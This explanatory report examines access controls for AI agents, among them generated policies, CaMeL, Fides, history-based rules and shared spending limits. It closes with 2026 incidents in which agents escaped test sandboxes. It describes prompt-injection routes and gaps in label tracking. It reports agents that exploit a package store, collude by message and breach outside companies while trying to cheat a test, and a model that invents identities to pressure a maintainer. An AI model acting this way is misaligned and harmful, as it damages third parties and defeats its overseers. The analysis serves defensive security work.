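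A model can also misread a request even when no attacker has tampered with its inputs. If it takes "clean up old branches" to include the shared repository, it may write that misreading into the policy, and the agent may then act on the same misreading with full permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated request can ask for more than the user intended. Conseca trusts whatever the user types, so it shares Progent's weakness when the user pastes in an attacker's instructions.

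MiniScope's solver doesn't use a model, but the plan it works from still comes from the agent. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, the solver will correctly identify the scope that permits deletion and prompt the user to grant it. Zhu and colleagues rely on the user to refuse. Their system shows her the extra scope, which is easier to judge than a long command, but she may still approve it out of habit.

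AgentBound uses a model to draft access control lists from a server's code and documentation, which a malicious author could have written to mislead the model. The security tests don't cover this, because Bühler and colleagues wrote the lists for most of the malicious servers by hand and generated the others from the harmless originals. A reviewer who knows what the server is for could catch an unnecessary permission, unless the reviewer is the malicious author.

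Developers can therefore still use generated policies despite the objection, but they should limit what those policies can grant. A person can write the few permanent denials, such as those on administrator commands and the permission file, and no generated rule should be able to lift them. Within those limits, a generated policy can only narrow what the agent could otherwise do, so the only harms from a bad one, compared with having none, are lost work and misplaced confidence. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect a similar division, in which experts' rules or the user's confirmation govern high-risk actions such as unlocking a door.

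### Two plans for one task

Even a perfect policy writer can grant too many permissions if it starts from the wrong plan, so Zhou and Zhang want agents to compare plans before asking for more.

Suppose the developer's test fails because of one oddly formatted order, and the agent needs a similar order to test its fix. It could make one up from the details in the error message, or it could copy all the production orders into the test database.

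| Permission | Make up an order | Copy the production orders |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the project and run the tests | needed | needed |
| Write to the test database | needed | needed |
| Push a new branch | needed | needed |
| Read every production order | not needed | needed |

Call the plans π₁ and π₂, and let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π needs. If the agent proposes π₂, a perfect solver grants exactly *A*(π₂). Measured against the plan, the surplus is zero. Measured against the task, it is

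*A*(π₂) \ *A*(π₁) = {read every production order},

which exposes every customer's order to the agent and to anyone who can mislead it. A user who sees only the second plan will probably conclude that the task requires this access.

The agent may have to explore before it knows which plans are possible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest allowing limited exploration first, then granting the access the chosen plan needs. The developer might let the agent read the error message and the structure of the orders table, which give it enough information to make up an order. If the made-up order doesn't reproduce the fault, the first plan isn't good enough, and the agent has a reason to ask for more access.

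Sometimes neither plan is clearly less intrusive. Another option is to read the single production order that breaks the test and use it without writing to the test database. This plan reads real customer data but changes no database, while making up an order changes the test database but reads no real customer data. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the subset test can't choose between them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to make such choices and doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

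A formula for ranking scopes will always select one, but its choice depends on the weights. If it favors the scope that permits the fewest operations, it will select one with a single operation that deletes a mailbox over one with twenty that look up harmless settings. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different formula, but whoever chooses the weights must then decide, before the task starts, how much worse deleting is than reading. Someone still has to write rules in advance, though a few weights are easier to write and check than a list of every permitted command.

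### A test that counts both errors

Most of the evidence counts only one kind of error. A tool that refuses everything prevents every attack, and one that permits everything completes every task it can. Let *P* be the effects that the user has authorised for a task, and *E* the effects that the controls actually allow. A useful test has to measure both

*P* \ *E*, the authorised work that the controls block, and

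*E* \ *P*, the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

Conseca's read-only baseline did badly on the first measure, and the permissive denylist did badly on the second. MiniScope's test measured surplus against a fixed plan, so it would miss the access to production orders in the example. A test of plans needs to accept any plan that stays within *P*, because different plans can complete the same task.

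To measure *E* \ *P*, testers have to examine the agent's permissions directly as well as record its actions. Zhou and Zhang observe that a normal run can leave excessive permissions unused. The token that the agent found at PocketOS would have looked harmless in any test where the agent didn't use it. Zhou and Zhang would also change the conditions partway through a run, for example by withdrawing a permission or making a service time out.

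Some studies come closer to this standard. *SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents can reuse, and restricts actions that the user's task doesn't require. It reports 88.56% fewer excessive actions, with legitimate tasks still completed. These results cover both blocked work and harmful behaviour, but counting triggered actions gives little information about permissions that were never used. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed standard for such evaluations and recommends that they report wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

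To settle the dispute, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks in the same sandbox under a short denylist, a carefully written allowlist and a generated policy. For the failing test, they would first list the permitted effects: changes to the project and the test database, and one new branch. They would let the agent choose its own plan, and count the permitted steps each set of rules refused and the approvals it required. Then, in an isolated copy of the system, they would use the agent's own access to attempt each forbidden effect by several routes and count the attempts that succeeded.

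If the denylist allowed no more forbidden effects than the generated policy, the policy's extra model calls and lost tasks would be hard to justify. If only the generated policy kept the agent away from production data without blocking the fix, that would be a strong reason to accept its occasional mistakes. The tasks would have to include unclear ones. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the reviewers of ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of whether agents choose tools with more privilege than they need, discarded cases in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous, which are the hardest to write rules for in advance.

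## Whether checking one action at a time is enough

Lampson's confinement problem means that a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a company lets its agent read customer files to do support work and send web requests to look things up. If the agent reads a customer's file and then sends the contents in a web request, both actions are permitted, but the customer's data has left the company. A rule on web requests can check the address and the text, but the text doesn't show where the agent got it.

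The developer's agent could cause a similar leak without any attacker by copying a production order into its test as sample data and then pushing the branch. Everyone with access to the repository could then see the customer's name and address.

Some engineers would track data as the agent uses it, so that the check on the push considers the order of the agent's actions. Others would record the agent's actions and write rules that depend on the record. Both approaches need more software than a check on a single call, and people who prefer simple checks doubt that the extra protection is worth it.

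### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything computed from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Microsoft for AI agents. Its confidentiality labels list who may read the data, and its integrity labels record whether the data is trusted or came from somewhere an attacker could have written to.

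When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of people who may read *x*. If the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*C*(*z*) = *C*(*x*) ∩ *C*(*y*),

and *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. For the failing test, the labels might be:

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | developer, contractor, support lead | trusted |
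| The project's code | developer, contractor | trusted |
| The production order | developer, support lead | untrusted, because a customer typed part of it |
| An explanation the model writes from all three | developer | untrusted |

Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
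- A message containing data *d* may go to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *C*(*d*).

The second rule covers the customer file. The program blocks any request to an outside website that contains data from the file, because the website isn't among the file's permitted readers, but it allows requests made only from public data. A planted instruction can still take effect, but this rule limits what the instruction can achieve. The first rule used alone lets confidential data leave when a trusted request calls for it, which is what the developer wants if she has asked the agent to send an order to a supplier.

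Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can trace precisely which inputs affected which output, as one can in an ordinary program. Costa and colleagues therefore give each answer the combined label of everything the model has read. One untrusted email then makes all the agent's later decisions untrusted, and the agent can no longer take any action with consequences.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

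Willison proposed a way round this in 2023, which he called the dual LLM pattern. One model plans and never reads untrusted data, while another reads the data but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, first published in 2025, develops the idea. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes the whole plan as a Python program.
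2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the results of tool calls in variables, which the privileged model never sees.
3. If a step requires understanding some text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tracks which values each new value depends on, along with their sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments against the security policies.

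If the developer asked why an order breaks the test, the plan might be:

```
order = read_production_order(1042)
cause = quarantined_model("Which field has an odd format?", order)
post_comment(pull_request, cause)
```

An instruction planted in the order's delivery notes can change the value of `cause`, but it can't add a fourth line to the program. If the program contains branches, untrusted data can also affect which one runs, but it can't create a new one.

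Planning first isn't enough to protect the data, because the quarantined model might return the customer's address as the "cause", so CaMeL also needs to track where data comes from. The interpreter records that `cause` came from the order, so a policy can block the comment if the pull request is visible to anyone who isn't allowed to read the order.

Independent runs confirm that CaMeL stops attacks, but also show that it keeps agents from completing many tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. The SecureClaw system completed 59. SecureClaw's designers had to connect CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks.

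Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks only. With policy checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as with the checks off. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a much higher rate, 67%, from CaMeL's own paper. Differences in models, policies and software could explain much of the gap. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. The 2026 runs support the claim about attacks but not the one about task performance.

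Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of the protection comes from planning first. In 97 of the banking set's 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack requires the agent to do something that a plan for the user's task would never include. Tracking matters only for the other 47. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore mostly evidence for planning before reading, and weaker evidence for the labels.

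Even planning first does not always stop attacks. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which branch ran, and two attacks succeeded.

### Fides: reading when necessary

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, plans one step at a time. It hides data in variables when showing that data to the planning model would make the model's context less trusted, and it shows the model everything else. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading the contents. It can also read them, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts what it can do.

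Fides can also limit how much the planner learns. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. An isolated model reads the emails and tells the planner only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it also puts the details in a separate variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. A yes or no is too short to contain a planted instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it.

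Zhou and Zhang point out that even a short answer can matter a lot. If the question is whether somebody has approved sending a draft outside the company, a "yes" can lead to the release of confidential data. The system has to check that the source of the answer has the authority to give that approval.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In the table, the ordinary agent puts everything it reads into one context. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers found the benchmark had misjudged.

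| | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that, under the same checks, Fides completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent across the four areas. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the lead was 16 points. But a company deciding whether to adopt Fides would compare it with its current agent, which probably has no such checks. Switching from an agent without checks to Fides cut GPT-4o's average completion rate from 84% to 50%. Newer models may lose less, since o1 used the variables more reliably than GPT-4o.

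The zero in the attack column also depends on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but nobody has a list of the fields that attacks will use in a real mailbox. The researchers also left the yes-or-no answers out of the test, so the results don't show how safe those are.

### Objections to tracking

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, defend information-flow control against the criticism that it reduces task completion too much. They accept that it has lowered completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but argue that the comparison is unfair because the protected agent never asks for help, while the unprotected one would, in real use, need a person to approve its riskier actions. They instead measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* actions that need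 a person's approval because the policy can't clear them, for different values of *k*.

Their agent, Prudentia, builds on Fides and tells the planner what the policies are so it can avoid breaking them. Without any human approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides. It also cut the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The counts assume a person would approve every action the policy blocked in a successful task.

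Prudentia can also prompt the user to *endorse* data, which means relabelling it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. People may well read one email more carefully than ten prompts, but if the user misses an eleventh item added by an attacker, the endorsement covers that item too. Prudentia has no matching option to *declassify* confidential data, which means relabelling it as more widely readable. Kolluri and colleagues think the decision to declassify depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each release separately.

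Somebody also has to supply the labels. A system can work out an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but a coding agent mostly reads source files, error messages and package documentation, written by many people over many years. Treating all of it as untrusted would leave the agent able to do almost nothing after opening the first file, while a planted instruction in a package would pass every check if all of it were trusted. CaMeL's way of planning also doesn't suit fixing a test well, because the agent can't tell which file to change until it has read the error.

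The tracking itself can have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the program leaves the variable alone because of a secret, its unchanged value can reveal something about the secret, yet the label stays public. They found another gap outside the interpreter, in a loop that retries failed plans. Each attempt can leak a little information through whether a policy blocked it, and the loop allows repeated attempts. Fides leaves a related leak open by design. It tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, because also blocking those inferences would rule out too much ordinary work.

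Garby and colleagues' remedy is a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that labels follow the data everywhere inside it. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file, as the task required, and labels cannot show that an endorsed file contains the wrong bill.

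An SC Media article from the security company Sophos reports that none of the mainstream harnesses, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, uses CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. Claude Code's automatic reviewer does something similar on a smaller scale, since it never reads tool results, but the agent it reviews still does. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate from the speed of GPT-4 that having a second model read ten emails could add more than ten seconds. They say another practical obstacle to adoption is that every tool needs its own policy, which becomes hard to manage across hundreds of tools.

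### Rules that remember earlier actions

A company can also catch some dangerous combinations without labelling any data, by keeping a list of what the agent has done. A history-dependent rule allows or blocks an action based on both the action and this list, while a single-call rule uses only the action. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds history-dependent rules to CaMeL using temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

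In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business AWS released Strands Box, an open-source sandbox with such rules built in. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it confines the agent with macOS's Seatbelt, so the agent can reach anything outside only through four checkpoints, which handle shell commands, Python code, calls to MCP servers and network traffic. Each checkpoint consults a policy engine that blocks any action that no rule permits, and all four write to the same history. A rule can therefore connect a file that a Python script read with a web request that a shell command tries to send.

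Three of its example rules show what memory adds and what it leaves open:

| Rule | What the engine must remember | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Push only after the tests pass | The test result | The agent may have made the test easier, or changed the code after the tests passed. |
| Spend at most $100 a day through a payments service | The day's total | A payment within the limit may go to the wrong supplier. |
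| Send no web request after reading from the customer directory | Whether the agent has read anything there | Customer data may also be stored somewhere else. |

The developer could tighten the first rule by requiring the tests to pass after the last change to the code and making the original test read-only. The last rule amounts to a single confidentiality label for the whole session. A single label is much easier to set up than a label on every value, but once the agent opens one customer file, it can't even look up public documentation.

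When a rule blocks a request, the agent can find out which rule it was. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt fails with an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait and try again.

AWS acknowledges the drawbacks of Strands Box. If a user grants the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system enforces that grant and the history never records what the agent reads there. A user who gave direct access to the customer directory would therefore disable the rule on web requests without any warning. The policy language can look hard to read and write, although Marc Brooker of AWS says that the best coding agents already write it well. But an agent that writes its own policy is setting its own limits, so a person still has to check the policy. Strands Box is also a preview and so far runs only on Macs with Apple's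 own chips.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that tracks each session's history and spending and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. For its AgentDojo tests, each of the four areas needed its own action classification and list of forbidden combinations. Zhou and Zhang note that the system's guarantee holds only if those restrictions are adequate. A history rule catches only the combinations that somebody thought of, while labels can also catch an unexpected route from the customer file to the web.

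### Limits that disappear between components

Valid permissions can also fail together when one component doesn't pass on a limit that another enforced. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this in a system they built from agents that each used CaMeL and worked as designed on their own. A coordinating agent asked one agent for job applicants' details and told another to send a colleague a summary. The summary came from untrusted data, but the coordinator put it into the text of its instruction to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole text as its user's request, so an instruction planted in the database became part of a trusted plan, and the applicants' details went to an outsider.

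The system had no way to keep instructions and data apart when one agent called another. The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, sends them through separate channels and keeps the data's labels attached. In a wider test based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The fault is therefore rare in that benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it could deliberately exploit it. The researchers ran all these tests without data policies, which might have stopped the final message.

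Zhou and Zhang's mail credential failed in the same way. The user had set a limit of one recipient, but the credential lost that limit, so the mail service applied a rule that didn't include it.

Zhou and Zhang's general condition for avoiding such losses also covers policies and controls that use different terms. Let *P* be the policy the user approved, and ⟦*P*⟧ the set of effects it allows. Let *M*(*P*) be the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and *ℰ*(*M*(*P*)) the effects those controls actually allow. A policy may mention "buying an item" where a control deals with a web request to a shop, so a mapping *α* translates the controls' terms into the policy's. The user's limits survive only if

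*α*(*ℰ*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

The controls must allow only effects that the policy allows. They may be stricter than the policy, though this blocks some legitimate work. When the policy limits a total or the order of events, the condition applies to whole sequences of effects. A credential that named the right recipient and summary would still fail the condition if it worked twice, because the policy permits one message and the controls would allow two.

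A program can sometimes check the condition automatically. This requires a policy in a simple formal language, a translation that includes everything a call might affect when its effects are uncertain, and a guarantee that no action bypasses the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with an "effect contract" listing what it may read, send and change. Somebody would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed, and if it left out an effect, the check would pass when it shouldn't.

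### One purchase and two agents

Suppose a user wants one replacement laptop, and her agent passes the job to two helpers, A and B, each with permission to buy one. The policy allows either no purchase or one, but the controls also allow A to buy a laptop and then B to buy another. In the policy's terms, that sequence is two purchases, which is outside ⟦*P*⟧.

Zhou and Zhang's solution is a shared record in which a helper has to reserve part of the limit before it buys anything. Let *N* be the number of items permitted, *b* the number bought and *r* the number reserved. A helper may reserve *q* items only if

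*b* + *r* + *q* ≤ *N*.

The record must check this and add *q* to *r* in one indivisible step. Otherwise both helpers could find one item available before either reserved it. With *N* = 1, the purchase might go like this:

| Event | Bought | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A reserves one item and sends its order. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B tries to reserve one, and the record refuses. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
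| A's connection times out before the shop replies. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms A's order. | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If A's order times out, the shop may have accepted it or may never have received it. Releasing A's reservation at that point could let B buy a second laptop, but keeping it forever would leave the user with no laptop if the order had failed. The record should therefore hold the reservation until somebody confirms with the shop whether it accepted the order.

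A could also try again after the timeout. Many services let a program attach an identifier to a request so that they can detect and ignore repeats. This works for conventional software, which sends the same request each time. An agent may respond to the timeout by trying another shop or splitting the order, and then the identifier no longer matches. The reservation has to apply to the user's whole purchase, whichever shop or tool the agent uses next.

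### What withdrawing permission can't undo

Suppose the user changes her mind during the timeout and revokes the permission. The helpers can't send another order, but the first one may already have gone through. Revocation affects only what the agent has still to do:

| When the user revokes permission | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|
| Before the agent reads a file | The read |
| After the agent has stored a copy | Later use of the copy, if the controls cover it |
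| After the agent has submitted a request | The effect, but only if the service can cancel it |
| After a recipient has the data | Nothing |

Services differ in whether they can cancel a request, recognize a repeat or report what happened to an order. Zhou and Zhang want recovery rules to depend on which of these a service can do. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, makes revocation more useful because the owner can still cancel a deletion after the agent has requested it. Nothing can make up for a leaked customer file the way a refund can make up for an unwanted laptop.

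Delegation also complicates revocation, because an agent may have received authority from more than one person. When a user revokes her permission, VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, removes that link in the chain of delegation and lets the agent continue if it still has authority by another route. This protects other people's work, but the user may wrongly assume that the agent has stopped altogether.

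### The case for simpler checks

People who prefer simple checks reply that this machinery has to work correctly, and that each addition gives it another way to fail. Brooker says that his own product, Strands Box, has to trust complex code such as its interpreters, where "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote that code in Rust, a programming language that prevents some common errors, and tested it heavily. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism calls for protection systems small enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

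Experience so far partly supports them. The gaps in CaMeL were in the software that tracks labels, and the proxy that let files out of Claude Cowork was Anthropic's own.

Some dangerous combinations also have simple remedies. SC Media describes the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent may have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. The company with the customer files could use one agent that reads them and has no network access, and another that searches the web and can't open them. It wouldn't need labels or history, as long as the two agents can't exchange data freely. In the laptop example, the user could give both helpers the same prepaid card, with only enough money for one laptop. The card company would then keep the shared record, which it already has good reasons to keep accurate.

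But SC Media also concedes that the agents people most want tend to need all three abilities. A support agent, for example, must read customers' records, read their emails and write back to them. Rules that check one call at a time can limit its replies to existing customers, but they can't stop it from sending one customer's details to another. Labels can prevent this because they give each record its own list of readers. For such an agent, the extra code is justified even if it has flaws, as long as it doesn't replace the sandbox or the access lists. A bug in the tracking then leaves the company with the protection it had before.

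If the database removes the customer's name and address from the faulty order before giving it to the developer's agent, the agent can push whatever it has read without exposing either. The delivery notes may still contain personal details that a customer typed, so the developer should read the new test before merging the branch.

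## Whether the limits hold against capable agents

Sandboxes, access lists and policy engines are software, so they can have flaws and people can set them up wrongly. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments that were supposed to be sealed and broke into other organisations' systems. Some engineers conclude that companies need to apply well-known security methods more carefully. Others think agents have become so good at finding unexpected routes that ordinary mistakes are now too dangerous, and that some models should not have such access at all.

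### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. They shared one service, an internal package store for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the store had its own internet connection for downloading packages. The agents exploited flaws in the store, some of them previously unknown, to send their own requests through that connection and leave messages for one another. The store was a confused deputy because the agents used it to exercise a network permission they lacked.

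The agents therefore defeated limits that were in place. They then found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Using these and other unknown flaws, they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Others gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

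Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Days earlier, many agents had found the answer they needed, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

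One agent hesitated because its task didn't cover Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The other agent had no authority to approve this. Some agents refused to take part, but a boundary that depends on every agent refusing is weak when many agents are running.

OpenAI ran these tests without the system prompts, automatic review and classifiers that protect its products, and without its monitors of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may reflect hindsight, because OpenAI tuned a monitor during the investigation to the behaviour it had found.

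Staff had also missed earlier warning signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a package store outage in early July didn't know what this meant. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, but the agents found another way out within days.

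OpenAI has since quarantined the internal research model behind most of the attack. The company is moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls so that one compromised service no longer opens a route to the internet. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, during all training and testing with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says this adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion lasting days, but too slow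 to stop something like the PocketOS agent's deletion of a database, which took nine seconds.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar breaches. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. Claude was supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments. The prompts told Claude that the machines had no internet access and that everything was a simulation.

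Here the limit was misconfigured, and no agent had to defeat a sandbox. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that guard its released models against misuse, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It had kept their ordinary safety training. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The four models behaved differently:

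| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Attacked after failing to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
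| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The first three incidents Anthropic found mostly involved basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. None of the organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter that the earliest breach in Anthropic's July account went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January breach went unnoticed for even longer.

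Anthropic at first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the prompts had misinformed the models. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when it was clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

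Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic added a classifier that responds to an attempted escape by blocking the tool call before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation.

Outside companies that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. Their prompts must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say it has no access, so that the instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. A false claim of no access may mislead the model.

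### The September lapse and other cases

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that this was OpenAI's second training pause since July.

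A query to a chatbot may do little harm in itself, but an agent can use the same connection to send data out. The lapse also meant that another network limit had failed within a month of OpenAI's report on the July attack, which casts doubt on the view that OpenAI had solved the problem in August.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a July test. According to Anthropic, the institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the test. Kumari describes a fuller October review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The review found that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. Anthropic had again disabled the safeguards it uses for general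 release.

In the same institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI notes that the agents had no instructions about what internet use was allowed, which the institute considers a possible cause.

In October the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark. When the researchers substituted a local copy, some agents recognised the copy and found the real server, which they could still reach over the network. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

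### Which parts have held

Isolation has a more encouraging record in Anthropic's products. Files could leave Claude Cowork through a proxy that Anthropic built itself, but the hypervisors, container software and system-call filters the company relies on have all held. Established tools have withstood well-funded attackers for years, so Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on the newer parts around them before code execution launched in claude.ai.

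Some of Claude Code's faults arose because it read a project's settings before asking users whether they trusted the project's folder. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review a change could therefore run the stranger's code before answering. Even a perfect sandbox around the agent's commands wouldn't have prevented this, because the code ran during start-up. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as they would a request from the internet.

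The July attack complicates the rule that established parts hold and custom ones fail. OpenAI used another company's existing product as the package store. But that product was designed to distribute software, not to contain hostile programs, and a long record of use is evidence of security only against the kinds of attack the software has faced.

The agents also took over an application on Modal, a cloud platform that runs customers' code in sandboxes, and used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer, whom Willison quotes, said that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone and that the platform's isolation was not compromised, so isolation built for the purpose held in this case as well.

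### Better engineering or less access

A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that these faults are familiar. Companies have long had firewalls with forgotten gaps and accounts with too many permissions. In the manager's view, companies need fewer unintended routes and regular tests of those that remain, rather than a new theory.

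Anthropic's searches lend this some support. In recent internal tests using its own sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models used several misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, also found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had attacked outsiders during its own evaluations. Searches can miss things, as Anthropic's first one did. The company's later automated scan of about 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again and nothing comparable.

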